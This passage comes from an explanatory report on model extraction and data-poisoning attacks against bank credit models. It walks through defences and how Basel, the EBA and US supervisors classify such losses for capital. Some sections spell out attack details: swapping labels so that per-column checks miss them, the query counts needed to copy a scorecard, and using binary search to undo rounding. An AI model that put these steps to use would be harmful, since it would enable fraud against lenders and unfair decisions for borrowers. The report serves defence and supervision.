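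An accomplice could even leave every total unchanged by swapping the job histories of 30 defaulted loans in the segment with those of 30 repaid loans outside it. The segment would still have 1,000 loans and the lender 2,000 recorded defaults, but the segment would contain only 70 of those defaults. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, proved that checking one column at a time can't find this kind of tampering, and demonstrated the attack on image generators. To find it, a bank must compare pairs of columns with figures it knows to be clean. With 50 inputs, there are 1,225 pairs. FinRegLab reports that some banks have added checks on combinations of inputs, though these are meant to catch shifts in the applicant population rather than tampering.

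The most promising existing check is probably swap-set analysis, in which a lender lists the people whom a new model would approve and the old one would refuse, or the reverse. In this case the list would show an entire segment moving from refusal to approval before the lender made any loans based on the new model. But the tampered data fully support the change, so rerunning the statistics would only confirm it. The reviewer would have to check the original loan records.

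According to FinRegLab, many banks let developers refit an approved model on newer data with some testing but without repeating the full validation. This saves time but makes it easier for poisoned records to affect the model.

### Back-testing the 30 labels

A back-test compares a model's predictions with what borrowers later did. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 new loans to the segment. The model predicts 70 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.07 × 0.93), or about 8.1. The true default rate is still 10%, so about 100 borrowers default. That is 3.7 standard deviations above the prediction, which would almost never happen by chance.

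With 100 new loans, the poisoned model predicts 7 defaults and about 10 occur, an excess of only 1.2 standard deviations. If the lender investigated whenever it saw 12 or more defaults, it would catch the poisoned model only about 30% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time with a correct model. It would need about 500 loans to catch the poisoned model 80% of the time at the same false alarm rate.

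The lender also has to test the segment separately. If these 1,000 loans were among 50,000 new ones with 2,000 predicted defaults, the 30 extra defaults would put the whole portfolio only 0.7 standard deviations above its predicted total. But a lender that tests 200 segments, each with a 5% false alarm rate, should expect about ten false alarms even from a good model. Defaults also aren't independent, because they rise everywhere in a recession, so the lender should check whether the segment did worse than others.

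Either way, the lender waits about a year for the outcomes, and by then it might have lent $100 million and lost $1.35 million more than it predicted. It could limit the extra loss to about $67,500 by starting with 500 loans of $10,000 each, but it would then have to wait a year before expanding, even into segments where the model is right.

If poisoning leads the lender to refuse good borrowers, there are no loans to those borrowers to back-test. To detect the mistake, the lender would have to approve a few of the applicants its model rejects and accept the losses if they default.

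### Limiting who can ask, and how often

A lender can require proof of identity before giving a quote and limit how many quotes each person gets. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an essay about ordinary tree-based and linear models, recommends both measures, along with slowing down the model's answers, but doesn't test any of them.

The value of query limits depends on how many queries the attacker needs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao et al., 2025) gives a figure of one to four queries per unknown parameter for linear models. A scorecard with 20 inputs has 21 unknown parameters, so the attacker needs 21 to 84 queries if the lender returns exact probabilities. A limit of 100 quotes a day would not stop this attack. A limit of five a month for each verified person would force the attacker to use between five and 17 identities,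 or to wait up to 17 months, by which time the lender may have retrained the model.

Strict query limits annoy customers who are comparing several loan sizes. They also can't apply to a broker who sends hundreds of genuine applications a month, so an attacker could still get around them with a broker's stolen login. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a different defence, which makes each user's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. That could require a lot of computing from someone sending millions of queries to a language model, but it would require very little from someone who needs only 84.

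### Giving away less in each answer

Rounding is the cheapest way to reveal less, but it barely helps protect a simple scorecard. From three PDs rounded to the nearest whole percent (5%, 27% and 10%), someone copying the invented lender's model can still estimate its coefficients as about −2.94, 1.95 and 0.75, close to the true −3, 2 and 0.8. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points changes only the second estimate, to 1.85.

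A patient attacker can remove the remaining error. If a small increase in utilisation changes the rounded answer from 7% to 8%, the PD at that point must be 7.5%. Halving the search range ten times locates the point to within a tenth of a percentage point of utilisation. With three such points, the attacker can work out all three numbers almost exactly, provided the points are not all at the same PD or on one straight line. This takes about 30 queries instead of three.

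Returning only "approve" or "refuse" hides more. The attacker can no longer recover the invented lender's PDs, although about 20 queries still reveal where the cutoff lies. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, gives results for a model that sorts small images into ten classes. They show how accurate the copy was when the attacker took the answers at face value and when the attacker allowed for the defence:

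| What the service returned | Copy's accuracy, simple attacker | Copy's accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 87.32% | 87.32% |
| Rounded scores | 86.91% | 86.70% |
| The top answer only | 83.51% | 84.04% |
| Scores altered by a defence called QUEEN | 10.00% | 84.24% |

Rounding the scores made almost no difference. Withholding them made the attacker's copy about four points worse, or 13 points worse with another way of choosing queries. Under QUEEN, the simple attacker's copy did no better than guessing, but an attacker who ignored the scores and trained only on the top answers got back to 81.17%.

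In tests against three attacks, the defence in *D-ADD* (2025) left copies little better than random guessing, while the real model lost less than 0.1% of its accuracy. The defence may be very good, but such results call for caution because QUEEN also looks excellent against an attacker who uses its answers as given.

Withholding scores also has a commercial cost, because brokers may want them. A lender that charges riskier borrowers more can't hide its scores completely anyway, because the rate it quotes reveals part of the score.

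A lender might prefer to shorten its explanations where the law allows. Magara and colleagues tested this with LIME, a popular explanation tool that sorts each input into bands and can reveal the edges of those bands. In the 12 cases where these edges clearly helped the attacker, edges that the attacker estimated from separate data worked slightly better, by 0.7 percentage points on average. The service's own edges gave an advantage, of about five points, only when the attacker's data covered well under half of the possible answers. Hiding them therefore gives little protection against anyone with a reasonable sample of borrowers. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes explanations that are always true of the model but chosen to reveal little else about it. The paper presents this as the first known method to do both.

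### Adding noise to the answers

A lender could also add random noise to its answers. Suppose the invented lender adds fresh noise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, to the applicant's log-odds in each answer. An attacker can send the same application 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.05. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, prove that no other way of combining repeated answers has a smaller worst-case error.

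If the lender always gives the same application the same noise, an attacker can't average the noise out by resubmitting that application. The attacker can still send near-duplicates, which is easy on a loan form. For example, changing utilisation from 30% to 30.1% moves the log-odds by only 0.002 but produces new noise.

*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) suggests a defence for systems that choose among many possible plans. The defence alters answers only when two or more plans are almost equally good. It stores one altered answer for each such set of plans, so near-duplicate queries usually get the same answer. A lender with only two possible decisions would gain nothing, because everyone close to the cutoff would get the same stored answer, which would only move the cutoff.

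Noise is also unfair to borrowers. An applicant with 10% utilisation and a 40% debt ratio has a PD of 7.7% and should get the loan. With the noise described above, the lender would refuse that applicant 47% of the time. The lender could add noise to the displayed score and leave the decision unchanged, but then the attacker would use the decision instead.

Wang and colleagues propose adding noise only to the answers given to suspicious accounts. They can adjust the noise to bring a model's accuracy within about 1% of a chosen target, and copies trained on the noisy answers generally became correspondingly less accurate. They argue that a provider can then flag accounts more freely, since a mistaken flag no longer means a ban. That makes sense for a company selling image recognition, but a lender that flags an honest person by mistake could give them the wrong answer about a mortgage.

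Even adding quite heavy noise to a model's answers may not prevent theft. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a defence that reverses 10% of the answers, and concluded that it is hard to protect a model this way even with a real loss of accuracy. A lender that did the same to 10,000 applicants would give 1,000 of them the wrong decision.

### Spotting copiers and marking copies

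Some attacks produce recognisable patterns. An attacker searching for a cutoff might submit the same person's application eight times, changing only the income, with each change half the size of the last. O'Reilly suggests counting how many similar applications the lender has recently received and sending the case to a human reviewer if there are several. It also suggests training the model to penalise applications with many near-duplicates, which seems a worse idea because colleagues with similar pay could look like near-duplicates.

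Honest customers also change one number at a time to see what they can afford. Wang and colleagues warn that heavy legitimate use can look the same as copying spread over many accounts. *ADS-C* (2026) adds that many detectors look for unrealistic inputs, so they won't catch an attacker who sends realistic ones.

False alarms would be a serious problem even with a good detector. Suppose 100,000 people use a lender's quote tool in a month and five of them are copying the model. A detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag four or five copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. The lender could reasonably ask everyone flagged for more identification, but it could not acceptably refuse them all a quote.

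A watermark is meant to identify a copy after the theft. *RADEP* (2025) describes one called DAWN, which uses a fixed rule to change some of the answers the model returns. A copy trained on these answers tends to reproduce the deliberate mistakes, which helps the owner prove where the copy came from. *ADS-C* points out that watermarks do not prevent copying.

For a lender, each deliberate mistake is a wrong decision about a real applicant. A lender that changed one answer in 200 would misjudge 50 of every 10,000 applicants. The lender also needs to find the copy and query it. That might be possible if a rival used the copy to give online quotes, but a fraudster would keep it on a private computer.

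### Protecting the records

The broker's accomplice needed permission to change loan outcomes. A lender can restrict that permission, require a second person to approve each change, and log who made it and when. Thirty corrections by one employee, all in the same segment and all from "defaulted" to "repaid", would be easy to notice in the log. The lender can also store a digital fingerprint of each dataset, a short code calculated from the data. If someone later alters the data, the code will no longer match, but this check can't detect a record that was false from the start. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and slower correction of honest mistakes.

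A stronger check is to compare the training labels with the loan ledger, the accounting record of money lent and received. A loan marked "repaid" should have payments to match. Comparing totals would show 1,970 defaults in the training data and 2,000 in the ledger. If the accomplice had swapped job histories instead, the totals would agree, so the lender should check each loan against the ledger and compare its other fields with the original application.

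If the lender can't match every loan by computer, it can use the swap-set analysis to choose which loans to check by hand. Checking 500 of the 50,000 loans at random gives only a 26% chance of finding at least one of the 30 false labels, while checking 100 of the 1,000 loans in the segment gives a 96% chance.

Checking labels against the ledger doesn't work if the same person can change both. Some mismatches will also be innocent, such as when a bank has sold a loan or agreed new terms, and someone has to sort these out. The ledger is much less useful for fraud models, because an unreported fraud looks like a normal payment there too.

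### Removing suspicious records

A bank can also look for bad records in the training data. Outlier removal deletes records that are far from all the others or whose labels disagree with those of similar records. This could catch a crude backdoor that uses a strange combination of values, but it could make the broker's attack worse.

After the attack, 930 of the segment's 1,000 loans are labelled "repaid". The 30 false labels match the majority, so a filter that flags labels that differ from the majority would keep them and flag the 70 genuine defaults. If the lender deleted those, the segment's PD would fall from 7% to zero. Such filters will work poorly on credit data because real defaults are nearly always in the minority.

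Removing outliers from training data could also harm unusual applicants. According to FinRegLab, about a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, and this group includes disproportionate numbers of younger people, people on low incomes and households of colour. Their records are more likely to look odd, and if a lender deletes many of these records, its model will have less data on such borrowers and will probably judge them less accurately.

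Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) deletes records that make the model less accurate. The bank trains the model with and without a record, or a batch of records, and compares the results on data it trusts. The 30 false labels would pass this test if the bank measured accuracy by whether the model correctly predicts default or repayment, because the model would predict repayment for everyone in the segment whether their probability of default (PD) was 7% or 10%. A bank that compared PDs with default rates would do better, but only if it had enough trusted records from the segment.

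RONI is also slow. Testing 50,000 loans one at a time takes about 14 hours if each training run takes a second, and nearly a year if each takes ten minutes.

Filters have also failed to protect language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) showed that poisoning could survive all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Training methods that tolerate false records

A lender can try to limit the harm bad records do instead of removing them. The simplest option is to choose a type of model that is less sensitive to them. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, a random forest withstood label flipping much better than logistic regression, but the flips did not target one small group.

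Some robust training methods give less weight to records that the model fits badly, because they may be errors. In lending, the worst-fitting records often belong to people who defaulted despite a low PD, so these methods share the weakness of outlier removal. Defences can also interfere with each other. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites evidence that training a model to resist misleading inputs may make it easier to copy.

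Certified defences guarantee mathematically that a decision won't change unless an attacker alters more than a stated number of records. Gupta and colleagues point to several, including one by Levine and Feizi that splits up the data. Suppose the invented lender divides its 50,000 loans into 101 parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. For one applicant, 80 vote to refuse and 21 to approve. Each flipped label affects only the part that contains it, so 29 flips can change at most 29 votes, which would still leave 51 to 50 for refusal. A 30th flip could reverse the decision.

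The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. Each part has about 495 loans. About ten of them are from the segment, and on average one of those ten defaults. Ten loans are too few to distinguish a 7% PD from a 10% PD. The lender would get a guarantee, but the decisions it covers would no longer take proper account of this group.

Gupta and colleagues' calculations are useful for finding fragile decisions, but they don't guarantee that a decision is robust. On US census data with 80,136 training records, they found that changing one person's result would take between 87 and 2,542 flipped labels on average. The lower limit was above zero for only 15% of the people tested. The lower limit also assumes that a straight line can classify every training record correctly after the labels are altered, whereas a real lender's model gets many of its training records wrong. On the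 loan data, where the lower limit averaged 111, the older attack used for comparison often succeeded with far fewer flips. Calculating the lower limit took up to four minutes per person, so 10,000 applicants could take nearly a month on one computer.

Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Its strength depends on a parameter, ε. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, and changing 30 records can multiply it by at most e^(30ε). For 30 records, the limit is a factor of 20 when ε is 0.1, which is little protection, and a factor of 1.35 when ε is 0.01, which is strong protection.

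Strong differential privacy would hide what the lender needs to know. A standard way to protect a simple count is to add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4/ε. For a segment with 100 defaults, an ε of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of about 141 defaults. At 0.1 it is about 14, so the lender could still learn roughly how risky the segment is, but a broker's accomplice could also still mislead the lender. The noise makes results much less accurate for small groups but has little effect on large ones, so the harm again falls mainly on unusual applicants. Differential privacy doesn't reliably prevent extraction either. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack that copied models protected by it, partly by repeating queries.

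### Going back to an earlier model

If a lender discovers that its data were poisoned, it can return to an earlier version of the model while it repairs the data. This requires dated copies of the data, the code and the model, as well as the old software. FinRegLab warns that updates to open-source tools can change a model's outputs or make earlier results impossible to reproduce, and some banks now package each model with the exact software it needs. But the old software may contain security flaws that later updates fixed.

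O'Reilly recommends running an older, simpler model beside the new one and sending an application to a person when the two disagree strongly. For the invented lender, the old model would give the segment 10% and the new one 7%, so the lender could notice the difference at once. But a new model should also disagree with the old one when it has learned something, so someone must work out which is right each time.

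A bank can roll back a fraud model quickly because it may discover the problem within days. A lender that discovers the problem through a back-test has to return to a version at least a year old, and loses anything valid the model has learned since. It also has to know when the tampering began, because an attacker who added false records at every retraining may have affected several versions. Even after rolling back, the lender will still bear the losses on loans it has already made.

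## Why do supervisors count these attacks as operational risk, and what does that do to capital?

Supervisors count model stealing and data poisoning as operational risk because they define operational risk by the cause of a loss, and those causes include dishonest staff, failed systems and outside attackers. The effect on capital is usually small because many losses from an attack on a lending model look like ordinary bad loans, and some jurisdictions ignore past operational losses when they set capital requirements.

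### What the definition covers

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank capital. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. It includes legal risk, such as fines, penalties and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

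If poisoned data made the invented lender refuse loans to nearly everyone from one ethnic group, a fine for discrimination would count as an operational loss. Operational losses would not include the profit it missed on those loans or the business it lost when customers read about the fine and left.

The definition doesn't mention AI, so it covers an attack on an old logistic regression as well as one on a neural network. It doesn't require anyone to have intended harm either. Intent matters only when a bank sorts its losses into the seven Basel event types:

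| Event type | What it covers | Basel examples that could fit an attack on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud, theft or deliberate rule-breaking involving at least one insider | Misappropriation of assets |
| External fraud | The same kinds of act by a third party | Hacking damage; theft of information |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Injury claims, discrimination, breaches of employment law | None |
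| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures towards clients; flawed products | Model errors; breach of privacy |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism | None |
| Business disruption and system failures | Failures of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | Software failure |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing, and problems with trading partners and vendors | Model or system misoperation; data loading error; outsourcing |

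The loss type a bank assigns to an attack doesn't change its capital, because the formula adds up losses of every type. But it affects what the bank and its supervisor can later learn from the records.

### Sorting four attacks

The EU now has a more detailed version of this table. The EBA's *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025) keeps the seven types, divides them into 26 categories and adds flags for features that cut across categories, such as cyberattacks or supplier involvement. A bank must put each loss in the most relevant category but can attach several flags. The report was a final draft. The European Commission's regulation on the subject came into force on 23 September 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

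Suppose an outsider copies the invented lender's model through a price-comparison site. The closest Basel example is theft of information, a type of external fraud that counts only if it causes a monetary loss. The EBA's closest category is data theft and manipulation, which covers both a bank's proprietary data and its customers' data. Neither fits perfectly, because the attacker took no file and used only answers the lender gave willingly. If the copy also revealed who had borrowed from the lender, any resulting claims might belong under breach of privacy, a different event type.

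An insider who sells the model file is easier to classify. Both systems treat this as internal fraud, and the EBA's description of that type explicitly includes theft or manipulation of data. The broker's attack is also internal fraud, even though the broker is an outsider, because the type requires only one insider and the accomplice who changed the labels works for the lender.

If an outsider breaks into a data feed and poisons it, the loss is hacking damage under Basel and data manipulation under the EBA's draft, but the bank can classify it that way only if it knows there was an attack. If it thinks the supplier made a mistake, it will probably record a data loading error, under execution, delivery and process management. If it notices only that the model's predictions are wrong, it may record a model error, under clients, products and business practices. The same attack could therefore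 be recorded under any of three event types, depending on how thoroughly the bank investigates.

If a bank unknowingly installs a vendor's poisoned model, the loss fits even more of the Basel examples: hacking damage, model error, model misoperation or outsourcing. The EBA has no separate category for vendors, so the bank flags the supplier's involvement and classifies the loss by the underlying event, which would probably be data manipulation if the bank discovers the backdoor. If a vendor's employee planted it, the bank might also have to consider internal fraud, because the EBA's definition of an insider includes any party with "a direct relationship to the institution". Any damage the vendor pays for directly doesn't count as the bank's loss under the Basel standard.

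Under the EBA's draft, a bank must attach the model-risk flag to losses from faulty model design or misuse of a model, and may attach it to losses from poor data management. It can't attach the flag to losses in any other category, including internal fraud and data theft and manipulation. A bank that correctly identifies poisoning therefore can't flag the loss as model risk, though it could if it mistook the poisoning for poor data management. A supervisor who searched for model-risk losses would miss the attacks that banks had identified correctly.

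### When the loss looks like a bad loan

An operational failure can cause a credit loss, known as a boundary loss. Under Basel rules, a bank excludes this loss from its operational loss data if its credit risk-weighted assets, which are used to calculate capital for credit risk, already account for it. Otherwise, the bank includes it. This prevents the bank from holding capital twice against the same loss.

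The broker's attack left the invented lender $1.35 million short on $100 million of loans. The borrowers were real people who failed to repay, so the lender would normally treat their defaults as credit losses even after discovering the false labels. Operational losses would include fees for outside investigators and lawyers and the cost of restoring the old model, but not the cost of building a better one. The operational records might therefore show a loss of about $200,000 from an attack that cost more than $1.5 million.

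The attack could also reduce the capital the lender holds against the loans. Suppose the lender has permission to use its own probabilities of default (PDs) to calculate capital, and the model that estimates them was trained on data with the same 30 false labels. The Basel credit formula for ordinary consumer loans is meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. If the lender loses 45% of the balance on each default, the formula requires about $6.0 million for these loans at the true PD of 10%, but only about $5.5 million at the poisoned PD of 7%.

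The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because PDs used for capital are based on several years of data and include a margin for error. The new defaults would also eventually raise the PDs again. A lender that uses the regulator's fixed risk weights instead of its own PDs would see no reduction.

The Basel standard treats trading losses differently, counting operational losses related to market risk as operational. The EBA lists inadequate data quality among the causes of such losses, so if poisoned data made a bank's trading model buy the wrong shares, the loss should go into the bank's operational loss data. Poisoning a trading model may therefore raise a bank's operational risk capital, which poisoning a lending model usually won't do.

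Attacks on fraud models should also show up in the operational data, because a bank that refunds a customer for a stolen payment has suffered external fraud. But the data can leave out small losses. The Basel threshold for recording a loss is €20,000, and national supervisors can raise it to €100,000 for larger banks' calculations of average losses. Suppose criminals use a copied fraud model to design 500 payments of €100 each. The Basel standard requires banks to group losses with a common root cause, so a bank that traces the payments to the copied model records one loss of €50,000. If it doesn't trace them, it has 500 separate losses, each below the threshold.

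### Why a copied model may cost nothing on paper

A bank's operational loss data contain amounts that affect its accounts, such as write-downs, legal fees, repair costs and money set aside for claims. Copying a model may cause none of these. The original still works, so the bank has nothing to repair and usually no reason to write down the model's value.

The main cost of a stolen model may be lost profit. Suppose a rival uses the copy to find borrowers whom the bank overcharges and offers them cheaper loans, and the bank's profit falls by €5 million a year for four years. That €20 million won't appear in the operational loss data, because the bank can't record losing income it never had. Losing customers to a better-informed competitor also looks like strategic risk, which the definition of operational risk excludes. If the bank sues the rival, it may record only its legal fees as an operational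 loss.

Leaving forgone profit out of operational losses is a reasonable way to set capital, which exists to absorb losses that could make a bank fail. Missing out on some profitable loans is unlikely to do that, and nobody can measure the missing profit reliably. But the omission means a bank can't use its operational loss history to judge how much model theft costs or how much to spend on preventing it.

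### The capital formula

The standard formula starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size based mainly on its income and expenses from interest, fees and trading. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of the indicator by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The result is the business indicator component. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion, it is:

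€1 billion × 12% + €1 billion × 15% = €270 million

The formula then adjusts for the bank's record. The loss component is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. If these average €18 million, the loss component is also €270 million. A multiplier compares the two components:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component / business indicator component)^0.8)

Here the components are equal, so the multiplier is ln(e), which is 1. The bank's capital requirement for operational risk is the business indicator component times the multiplier, or €270 million.

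Suppose an attack on a model causes an additional €20 million loss that the bank does record as operational. Its ten-year average rises by €2 million to €20 million, and the loss component rises to €300 million. The ratio of the two components is 1.11, which gives a multiplier of about 1.032. If the business indicator stays the same, the requirement rises by about €8.6 million to €278.6 million. The loss stays in the calculation for ten years.

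The bank has to hold the extra €8.6 million as capital, but it doesn't lose it. If shareholders expect a return of 10% a year, holding it costs about €0.86 million a year, which is small next to the original €20 million loss. A loss of €1.35 million, the same number as the broker's shortfall but in euros, would raise the requirement by only about €0.6 million.

The multiplier also gives banks a reason to classify doubtful cases as credit losses. With no operational losses, this bank's multiplier would be about 0.54 and its requirement €146 million. Basel requires an independent review of the loss data, but a reviewer would struggle to spot poisoning that the bank hadn't recognised.

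In many places a €20 million loss wouldn't change the multiplier. The Basel standard sets it at 1 for banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less, unless the national supervisor allows them to use their loss data. Supervisors can also set it at 1 for every bank in their jurisdiction, which the EU has done, according to the EBA. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms that share operational loss data, lists Australia as excluding loss history from the calculation and Canada as including it.

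Even with a fixed multiplier, an operational loss can slightly raise the capital requirement through the business indicator, which includes these losses under "other operating expenses". This happens only if those expenses exceed the bank's other operating income, because the formula uses whichever is larger. In that case, a €20 million loss would raise the three-year average by €6.7 million and the requirement by about €1 million.

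There is a good argument for fixing the multiplier for new kinds of attack. If no bank has recorded the theft or poisoning of a credit model, nobody can estimate from ten years of losses how likely one is. The drawback is that two banks of the same size have the same requirement, even if one checks its training labels against the loan ledger and the other lets any employee change them. Under the full formula, the careful bank would at least benefit if it avoided recorded losses.

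Supervisors have other ways to respond. Banks with a business indicator above €1 billion must publish their yearly operational losses for the past ten years even where the multiplier is fixed, although a yearly total won't show whether any of the losses involved a model. A supervisor can also require an individual bank to hold more capital, under rules known as Pillar 2. The amount can be based on imagined scenarios instead of past losses, so it could account for an attack that has never happened. According to *Operational Risk*, a summary of surveys by the trade publication Risk.net, half of banks use scenarios in this way for risks from third parties.

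### Operational, cyber, model or AI risk?

Banks disagree about whether AI is a risk of its own or something that makes other risks worse (*Top 10 op risks 2026* (2026)). In Risk.net's annual poll on the industry's biggest operational risks, AI rose from a handful of write-in votes in 2025 to fifth place in 2026, while cyber risk stayed first (*Top 10 op risks 2026* (2026)). The votes came in before Anthropic unveiled its Claude Mythos model (Osborn, *Op Risk Benchmarking* (2026)), so publicity about that model's hacking ability doesn't explain the rise.

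Risk.net's 2026 study of 61 banks found that accountability for AI risk was fragmented and that most banks lacked enough controls to contain it. *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that some banks give AI to specialist model-risk teams, while others want senior leaders to oversee it as a risk to the whole enterprise. So far, the model teams are mostly in charge. *Model Risk*, another Risk.net summary, reports that most banks have set up committees to govern AI, but it also finds that ownership is fragmented. These findings are only indirect evidence of how banks handle attacks on credit models, because they concern AI in general. A bank worried about chatbots giving bad advice could have given the same answers as one worried about poisoned data.

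One reason to call these attacks operational risk is that the definition already covers all four examples above, whatever technology the model uses. Another is that banks already have staff who collect operational losses and report them to the board. But the category is so broad that it also includes flooded branches and unfair dismissals, and classifying an attack this way doesn't show which controls to use.

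If a bank treated the attacks as cyber risk, they would go to the people who investigate stolen logins and study access records. ORX's industry classification lists information security, including cyber, as one of its 16 top-level risks (*Top risk review H1 2026* (2026)). That category suits the theft of a model file or a break-in at a data supplier, but it suits extraction through ordinary loan quotes less well, because nobody breaks into anything. A security team could also confirm that an employee was authorised to change 30 labels and not realise that the new labels were false.

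In the EU, labelling an attack as cyber can also bring it under different rules. The EBA's August 2026 consultation on how banks should manage operational risk left ICT risk, the European legal term for risk from information and communication technology, to separate legislation (A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework* (2026)).

Model-risk teams are better placed to notice poisoning, because they run the back-tests and can ask why a new model suddenly approves a whole segment. But they normally look for mistakes, and an attacker can choose false records that pass the usual tests. Extraction is even harder for them to detect, because it leaves the original model unchanged.

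A separate category would make the attacks visible and might settle who is responsible. But the EBA proposed a similar category for cyber losses and removed it from its final draft, because such losses can belong to several event types. An AI category would have the same problem, and might also leave out attacks on models that a bank doesn't consider AI, such as the invented lender's logistic regression.

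Flags seem a better solution, since one loss can have several. Experts quoted in Risk.net's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* expect flags to help banks track risks such as AI, although the EBA's draft contains no AI flag. A bank could record a poisoning loss as operational, flag it as both cyber and model risk so that both teams see it, and make one person responsible for the response. The EBA's draft doesn't allow the model-risk flag on data manipulation, so an EU bank would have to keep that flag in its internal records.

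## How do United States supervisors place these attacks?

US supervisors treat AI as something that changes existing risks, such as operational and credit risk, rather than as a separate risk. Their guidance on ordinary credit models doesn't mention theft or poisoning. A newer document covers the integrity of data and models, but it applies mainly to generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions for its user. Older security rules cover part of what the credit model guidance leaves out, mostly poisoning.

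Three federal agencies matter most here. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises most other state-chartered banks.

### The April 2026 guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026 these agencies replaced the model risk guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in 2011. Bankers call the old guidance SR 11-7 and the new SR 26-2, after the numbers of the Federal Reserve's supervisory letters. The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew its model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

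The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The invented lender's formula uses only multiplication and addition, but its weights came from statistical training, so it probably counts as a model. A formula with two inputs may not be "complex" enough to qualify, but a large ensemble of trees almost certainly is.

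The agencies define model risk as the potential for financial harm associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. Poisoning fits this definition well, because the lender approves the broker's segment based on a false 7% probability of default (PD). Theft fits less well, because the original model's output stays the same and the harm comes from decisions that a rival or a fraudster makes with the copy.

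US supervisors expect banks to give more attention to models that are complex, rely on weak data, affect large portfolios or serve an important purpose. They don't include how easily outsiders can query a model among these factors. A bank could class its model for small online loans as immaterial and do little more than monitor its performance, even though instant quotes make it the easiest of the bank's models to copy.

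The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also apply to a smaller bank with many complex models. The OCC supervises 961 banks, and only 54 of them have more than $10 billion in assets, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). At least 94% are therefore below the $30 billion threshold, although the few above it presumably do most of the lending.

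Even the largest banks don't have to follow the guidance. The agencies state that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an "unsafe or unsound" practice.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. Logistic regressions, tree ensembles and the neural networks that banks use to detect fraud are still covered.

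### Where an attack could still fit

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* does not mention theft, poisoning, attacks, security or cyber risk. It warns that a sound model can be risky if someone misuses it, but it seems to mean a bank that uses its own model for the wrong purpose. It mentions proprietary models only because a vendor's secrecy can make validation harder, and it does not discuss a bank's need to keep its own model secret.

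Several passages could still lead a bank to discover the 30 labels that the broker's accomplice changed:

- **Data quality.** The agencies include a critical assessment of data quality and inputs among the possible tests of a new model. A tester who compared the training labels with the loan ledger would find the false ones, but a tester who looked only for missing or impossible values would not.
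- **Effective challenge.** Independent experts should question a model throughout its life. One of them might ask why a whole segment had moved from refusal to approval.
- **Outcomes analysis.** Banks compare predictions with what happened, for example by back-testing. This could reveal that the segment's PD is too low, but only after the new loans have had time to default.
- **Shared data.** Banks should consider what could affect several models at once, including common data. That would help a bank trace false credit bureau records through all the models that used them.
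- **Conflicts of interest.** The agencies want clear accountability where employees' incentives conflict. Their example is a conflict between the teams that build and validate models, whereas the accomplice might work in debt collection.

The agencies recommend that banks validate vendor models, continue to monitor them, and understand their design and the data used to develop them. They acknowledge that a vendor may not hand over its code or data. Without these, a bank has to rely largely on performance tests, which a model with a backdoor can pass.

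The guidance also lets a bank use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent and the bank takes extra care, for example by limiting the model's use. This is sensible for accidental errors, which extra monitoring may catch, but it leaves a little more time for poisoned data to cause damage.

All these checks concern poisoning, and none would reveal extraction.

### The OCC's spring risk report

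The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026) covers the main risks to the banks the agency supervises. It lists data poisoning, but not model theft, among the "unique challenges" of generative and agentic AI, along with poor explainability, privacy problems, cyber threats and difficulties with validation.

In the same passage, the OCC says banks have overcome many of the main risk-management challenges of traditional AI. That may be true of challenges such as documentation and testing, but older types of models can be poisoned too. Costa and colleagues poisoned ordinary logistic regressions, and Tajalli and colleagues planted backdoors in XGBoost models. An examiner who relied on the OCC's wording might check a bank's chatbot for poisoned data but not its credit model.

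The report discusses poisoning under innovation but covers cybersecurity and fraud under compliance and operational risks. The cybersecurity passage treats AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, not as a target. The OCC takes the same approach in its cybersecurity report to Congress, where the AI entry under emerging threats is about criminals who use it.

### The November framework for examiners

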